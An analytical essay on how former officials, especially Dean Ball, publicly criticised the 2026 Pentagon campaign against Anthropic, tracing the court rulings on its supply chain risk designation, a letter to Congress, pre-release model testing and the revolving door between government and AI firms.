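Former advisers can say publicly what they used to say only in meetings. On 27 February 2026, the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Dean Ball called the treatment of the company "attempted corporate murder". Ball had been the main staff drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan.

Someone who recently worked in the White House may know what a policy was meant to achieve and who inside doubted it. When the critic comes from the president's own side, legislators in his party learn that they would not be alone in objecting. Judges and congressional staff can borrow the critic's arguments or wording, and people who were hesitating may sign a letter once someone with the right credentials has spoken.

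It is much harder to show that any of this changed a decision. Many former officials made the same points about Anthropic as the company's lawyers, so the officials might have influenced a ruling in its favour a lot or not at all.

### From a post to a court order

In a post quoted in Mediaite's *Former Trump AI Adviser Torches President’s War on Anthropic*, Ball wrote that Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to divest from Anthropic "if Hegseth gets his way". He added that he could not recommend investing in American AI or starting an AI company in the United States.

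The first part follows fairly directly from Hegseth's announcement, which barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. In its court disclosures, Anthropic lists Google and Amazon's cloud business as the only publicly held companies that own 10% or more of its stock. Losing both companies as investors and suppliers of computing power could well have destroyed Anthropic.

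Later events have given less support to his advice to investors. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion at the time, and by September its reported valuation had passed $900 billion. But Judge Rita Lin blocked the ban on commercial activity within a month, so this growth does not show that the ban would have been harmless.

Ball's old job made the post newsworthy, and Mediaite mentioned the job in its headline. That label made him sound closer to Trump than he had been, since he spent only five months in the White House, according to 80,000 Hours. But the label also made the criticism hard to dismiss as a political opponent's complaint.

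Judge Lin mentioned the phrase in court within four weeks. At a hearing on 24 March, she said that an amicus brief, a written argument from someone outside the case, had used it, and that she did not know "if it's murder", CBS News reported. She used it again two days later in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). "They might not be murder," she wrote of the government's measures, "but the evidence shows that they would cripple Anthropic."

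Lin, a judge on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, named neither the brief nor Ball. The wording is distinctive enough that his post was probably the source, though the brief may have quoted it from a news story. Lin based her finding of harm on evidence in the case, and her legal conclusions on the statutes, the government's posts and the Pentagon's memorandum, rather than on the phrase. In the introduction to her August ruling, she replaced it with a statement that officials had wanted to make a "public example" of the company.

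Outsiders' descriptions of harm beyond Anthropic were more useful to the March order. A judge asked to block a government measure before trial has to consider the public interest as well as the interests of the two sides. Lin cited "numerous amici" who had described such harm, including a chilling effect on open discussion of AI safety. Anthropic could testify about its own losses, but people at other companies and institutions were better placed to say whether they had become afraid to speak.

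Ball also took part in the other lawsuit, in Washington, where he and the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where he was a senior fellow, joined a brief asking the D.C. Circuit to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The group, which also included the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Saif Khan, filed again in April in support of Anthropic's main challenge. Khan had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, so people from two rival administrations were asking for the same result. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, and in September it upheld it.

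### The March letter to Congress

Thirty-five people wrote to the leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees on 5 March. About half had been military officers or had held defence, intelligence or security posts. They included the former CIA director Michael Hayden, two former secretaries of the Navy and a former secretary of the Air Force. The others included civil liberties lawyers, think tank staff, a trade union president and the chief executive of Inflection AI. Ball did not sign the letter, but his colleague Samuel Hammond did.

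*Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), a signed statement, asked Congress to set rules for AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and consider reserving supply chain designations for foreign threats.

The letter came too late to prevent the designation, because Anthropic had received the papers the day before. The letter still described the measure as "threatened", and Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon’s Tactics* also reported that Hegseth had not yet given formal notice. In June the Pentagon turned down Anthropic's own request for reconsideration, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026).

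By September, Congress had not narrowed the law, and the D.C. Circuit was still applying its reference to "any person". The signatories had named only the other statute, section 3252, which covers risks from "an adversary", and Anthropic won its case under that section. The ruling matched what the signatories wanted, but Lin reached it by reading the statute and the Pentagon's paperwork, and there is no sign that she needed a letter to Congress to do so.

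The letter could still have an effect in January, when the Democrats take control of both chambers, which they won in the November elections. Two of its four recipients, Senator Jack Reed and Representative Adam Smith, were the senior Democrats on their committees and would normally become chairs. They could then hold the hearings the signatories requested, although Trump could veto a new law.

The signatories needed to be more careful when they wrote that a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons is "consistent with" the laws of armed conflict, which is a weaker claim than saying those laws require a ban. If the laws did require one, the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" would already have excluded such weapons, and Anthropic would have had much less to argue about. The signatories partly acknowledged this by asking Congress to close loopholes. That is probably their best request, because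 it does not depend on who was right in the contract dispute.

### Former officials, officers and judges in court

Almost anyone can submit an amicus brief, and courts in prominent cases receive many that make little difference, as Gizmodo explained when employees of Google and OpenAI filed one supporting Anthropic. Former officials have a better chance of being noticed in a national security case. Judges are often reluctant to question the executive's opinion of a threat, but someone who used to assess threats can tell them when a claim is unusual.

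Former service secretaries, retired senior officers, former national security officials and 149 former judges supported Anthropic's request to suspend its designation as a supply chain risk. According to their lawyers, Gibson Dunn (2026), the former judges argued that ordinary judicial review has no exception for national security, and that the law does not let the government give an American business this label over a contract dispute.

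They lost at both stages. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit left the designation in place, though it said Anthropic would probably suffer "some irreparable harm" and promised to work quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority did review the designation, as the former judges' first argument called for, but found "ample support" for it (quoted in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

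The government won, although far more people and organisations had filed briefs supporting Anthropic. By 22 April dozens had done so in that court and none had filed for the government, though one think tank later did. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent came closer to what the former officials wanted, but she relied on a standard rule for interpreting lists, which a judge can apply without their help.

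The result went the other way in San Francisco. Former security officials filed another brief in June and called the designation a pretext for punishment. They used the statute's wording against the administration, arguing that it had tried to "introduce unwanted function" into Anthropic's system, according to MLex's *Anthropic risk designation 'punishment,' former national security officials say* (2026). This argument is clever but not very convincing, because the Pentagon wanted to remove two limits from a contract, which would not have changed the model.

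Lin ruled for Anthropic two months later and agreed with the brief about the motive, but the government's own documents are a more likely reason for her ruling than the brief. At a hearing on 30 July, she said the record, which consisted of papers the agencies had compiled, had "gotten worse for the government", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*.

The ruling's phrase "attempted corporate murder" came only from the outsiders, as did some of its evidence of fear among people outside Anthropic. The court's conclusion that officials had punished the company did not come only from them, because Anthropic had argued this from the start.

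The letter and the briefs also came from overlapping groups. John O'Farrell, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed the letter and joined a brief by investors (described in Chambers 2026). The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression signed the letter, and their organisations filed briefs. This overlap reflects good organising, which a prominent early critic can make easier. But counting every letter and brief as a separate judgement would exaggerate how many people had examined the question independently.

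### Ball's essay on licensing

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), dated 26 June, Ball discussed the government's new process for testing models before release. He recalled arguing at the time of Trump's order that its voluntary programme was really a licensing system. He said events had proved him right, since the government had forced Anthropic's Fable off the market and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies.

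He was right that the government's requests were not really optional, but officials had acted against Anthropic under export law, not the order.

Ball's most useful complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. He had left the White House the previous August, so he could not have known from his own work there whether the administration knew. Outsiders could check the rest of his claim, because the government had published no criteria.

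Ball also made an economic argument, in passages quoted by Willison (2026). He argued that developers recover their costs in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay shortens that period. He also argued that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI to the whole world, and that nobody spends $100 billion to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access".

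The first point depends on whose models the government delays. Suppose a new model is profitable for 20 weeks before a rival matches it. If the government holds back only that model for four weeks, its developer loses a fifth of that time. If it holds back every developer's models for four weeks, the rival is delayed too, and the profitable period is still about 20 weeks. Foreign competitors could shorten it, because they wouldn't have to wait. The June delays affected two companies unequally, so Ball's worry was reasonable, but it is a better argument against unpredictable delays than against a short review that applies to every developer.

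Within two weeks the government had lifted its controls on Fable and allowed a broad release of GPT-5.6, but it did not explain the requirement Ball most wanted explained. Both developers were already negotiating with officials, and no public evidence connects the decisions to the essay.

He had proposed a different approach a year earlier. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. An agency following that idea would examine how OpenAI manages risk across the company, without having to approve each new model before it goes on sale. This would avoid some of the delays he criticised in June, but it might miss a danger specific to one model, such as an unexpected ability to hack into banks' computer systems.

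### How far former officials move public opinion

Survey experiments suggest that criticism by people with authority has a modest effect on public opinion. *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (Jim Golby, Peter Feaver and Kyle Dropp, 2018) draws on nearly 12,000 interviews with Americans. Some were told what senior military leaders thought of a proposed intervention abroad, and others were not. Hearing that the leaders opposed the intervention reduced support by roughly 7 percentage points, while hearing that they approved increased it by roughly 3.

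The effect of criticism also depends on who is criticising whom. In *Shot by the Messenger* (2009), Matthew Baum and Tim Groeling found that when politicians commented on the Iraq war, statements that hurt the speaker's own party moved American opinion more than predictable ones. A Republican who criticised a Republican president was therefore more persuasive than a Democrat who did. This is the closest parallel to Ball's position, but it is a loose one, because he is an analyst who regularly criticises the AI industry as well as the government, and people who knew his work would have been less surprised.

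Experts can also lose credibility by taking sides. Floyd Zhang (2023), in *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise during COVID-19*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and showed some of them the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden. Trump supporters who saw the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less than those who didn't, and it barely changed anyone's opinion of the candidates. A retired general who criticises a president might similarly lose credibility with the people he most needs to persuade.

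None of these experiments tested a message from a former AI adviser. They also measured people's answers shortly after a single message, whereas someone following the Anthropic dispute would have heard Hegseth's side as well. People may have weaker opinions about AI procurement than about war, which could make them easier to persuade or less interested. In any case, the judges and the Secretary who decided Anthropic's status did not need public support.

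### What restrains a critic

A former official who held a security clearance must protect classified information for life, and can go to prison for disclosing it. People who had access to the most sensitive intelligence have usually also agreed to submit relevant writing to the government before publishing it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published without that review, even though the government did not claim the book contained classified information.

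Review before publication can catch secrets that authors may not recognise in their own work, but a slow review can hold back criticism until after the decision has been made. This was less of a problem for Ball than it would be for a former intelligence official, because the Action Plan he worked on was public.

Another law, 18 U.S.C. § 207, restricts former officials from representing others before the government. If an official took a personal and substantial part in a contract or another matter involving named parties, she may never contact the government on another person's behalf to influence that matter. For one year after leaving, senior staff also may not contact their former agency on someone else's behalf about official business. This one-year ban covers special government employees only if they worked at least 60 days in their final year.

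Neither ban stops a former official from writing an article in her own name. An official who helped negotiate the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic could criticise that agreement in a newspaper the week after leaving, but she could not lobby the Pentagon about it for OpenAI. She could still advise OpenAI privately on what its lobbyists should say.

The informal penalties can be worse. In April 2025 Trump revoked the security clearance of Chris Krebs, who had led the government's cybersecurity agency and contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. Trump also suspended clearances at SentinelOne, where Krebs worked, and Krebs resigned within days. Someone considering similar criticism has to consider the risk to her employer as well as herself, particularly if the employer sells to the government.

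Retired officers have reason to be careful too. Mark Kelly, a senator and retired Navy captain, appeared in a video reminding troops that they could refuse illegal orders, and Hegseth then moved to reduce his retirement rank. A judge temporarily blocked this in February 2026, about three weeks before the retired officers signed the letter about Anthropic. Their decision to sign is more impressive because they knew Hegseth was willing to pursue a retired officer over public statements, but that doesn't strengthen their legal argument.

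Loss of access is harder to observe. An adviser who still wants officials to take her calls may praise what she likes and say nothing about the rest. The public then hears criticism mostly from people who have given up on influencing the administration from inside or never expected to return.

#### David Nutt in Britain

In October 2009 the British home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt, a psychiatrist who chaired the council that advises ministers on illegal drugs, for his public criticism of government policy. Nutt had argued that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than several banned drugs, including cannabis. Johnson thought Nutt could not be a government adviser and campaign against government policy at the same time.

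Five other members of the council resigned in the following weeks, and Nutt set up an independent committee on drugs. Ministers did not adopt his view of cannabis. But in 2010 the government published principles that protected the academic freedom of its scientific advisers and committed ministers to explain publicly when they rejected advice. The dismissal and resignations had prompted scientists to demand such rules, so the influence of these events on the principles is much clearer than Ball's influence on any American decision.

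Johnson reasonably objected to advisers who campaign, because ministers need to be able to speak candidly with them. But Nutt was discussing his own field of research. If an adviser on AI testing had to stay silent about whether the tests work, the public would lose one of the few people able to explain the problem.

### Where critics work next

The Foundation for American Innovation, Ball's think tank, announced on 18 June, eight days before his essay was published, that he would join OpenAI on 6 July (*Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, 2026). Axios reported that his new team would shape the company's policy on frontier AI and its internal governance (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). He kept a non-resident fellowship at the Foundation, but his main employer is now a company that sells models to the government and submits them for testing, rather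 than one of the think tanks his biography lists.

The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that wants fewer industry figures in government, published a hostile profile of him in August. The group's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) lists his part in the Action Plan alongside his OpenAI job. That sequence makes it fair to ask whether a good record with industry helps a staff member get hired, but it does not show that he wrote the plan with OpenAI in mind.

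The Revolving Door Project also tracks senior Biden officials who now work for the AI industry. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 by 3 August and more than 100 shortly afterwards. According to the group's newsletter, OpenAI employed 22 of them, more than any other AI firm. The Daily Beast had earlier listed several at Anthropic, including Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology and national security at the White House. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, was advising the company.

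The tracker is useful for finding a critic's employer, but its total is hard to interpret. The researchers looked specifically for former officials in AI jobs, and they counted jobs at chipmakers, investment firms and consultancies with AI clients. They did not report what share of all senior Biden officials these people made up, or compare the figure with earlier administrations. The group acknowledges that some may have been looking for work after the new administration forced them out. A chip engineer with no role in lobbying also raises a different concern from someone who wrote export rules and now argues against them for a client.

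Such jobs also affect how officials receive criticism. Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic's hiring of former Biden staff had annoyed Trump officials working on AI long before the contract dispute. If one of those hires had objected to the designation, officials could have dismissed it as a Democrat defending an employer, which they could not say of Ball in February.

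### Weighing Ball and Sacks

The date of a statement matters because people often reinterpret a critic's earlier statements once they learn about his new job. First-hand knowledge matters too, and people can wrongly assume a critic has it because of his impressive former title. In 2020, 51 former intelligence officials, including Hayden, suggested in a public letter that emails from Hunter Biden's laptop looked like part of a Russian operation. They admitted they had no evidence of Russian involvement, and journalists later authenticated many of the emails.

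The table applies these questions to two statements by Ball and two by David Sacks, who left his White House post in late March 2026 but still co-chairs the advisory council PCAST.

| Statement | Position that day | First-hand knowledge | What might colour it | What readers can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on Anthropic, 27 February | Think tank fellow, about six months out of government | The aims of AI policy in 2025, but not the Pentagon talks | General dislike of heavy regulation | Hegseth's wording and Anthropic's shareholders |
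| Ball on licensing, 26 June | Ten days from starting at OpenAI | Drafting AI policy, but not the June decisions | The government was restricting an OpenAI model | Whether published criteria exist |
| Sacks on Anthropic's staff, 1 March | White House AI adviser | The administration's view of Anthropic | Loyalty to the government he served | Where Biden officials went |
| Sacks on the 30-day review, June | Co-chair of PCAST | His own talks with Trump about the order | AI investments and continued access | How the review affects release dates |

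Ball's February post remains fairly credible. Nothing public suggests that he was then discussing a job with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. A future OpenAI employee would have had little commercial reason to defend Anthropic's contracts, although every developer benefits if the government cannot destroy a supplier that refuses its terms. More importantly, readers did not have to trust him, because they could read Hegseth's ban and work out what it would do to a company that depended on Amazon and Google.

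The June essay needs more caution because Ball knew he was about to join OpenAI when he criticised a restriction on its new model. The job was already public, so attentive readers could take it into account. His views also predate the job, since he had argued against regulating individual models before he entered government. The job could still have influenced which problems he emphasised, such as the cost of delay to developers. His complaint about missing criteria would be just as strong if an opponent of OpenAI had made it.

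Sacks was still in office when he made his statement of 1 March, so it was not criticism by a former adviser. He wrote on X that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic "as soon as the admin was over", in a post that drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site. He was partly right, as Chhabra's job shows, but more of the officials on the watchdog's list had gone to OpenAI, which he did not mention in that remark. Anthropic's choice of staff is also very weak evidence of whether Claude was safe for the Pentagon to use.

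By June he had left the White House staff. He had helped bring about the shorter review period he praised, and he still had AI investments, so his praise is weak evidence that 30 days is long enough to test a model properly. His point that a short review avoids delaying new models is stronger, because anyone can compare 30 days with the pace of releases.

In May Sacks warned Trump privately that voluntary testing could turn into licensing, and in June Ball made much the same argument in public. Both men favour light regulation, and by then both had a financial connection to the industry, so their agreement adds little independent support for it. But because Ball made his argument in public, people who disagreed could answer it point by point.
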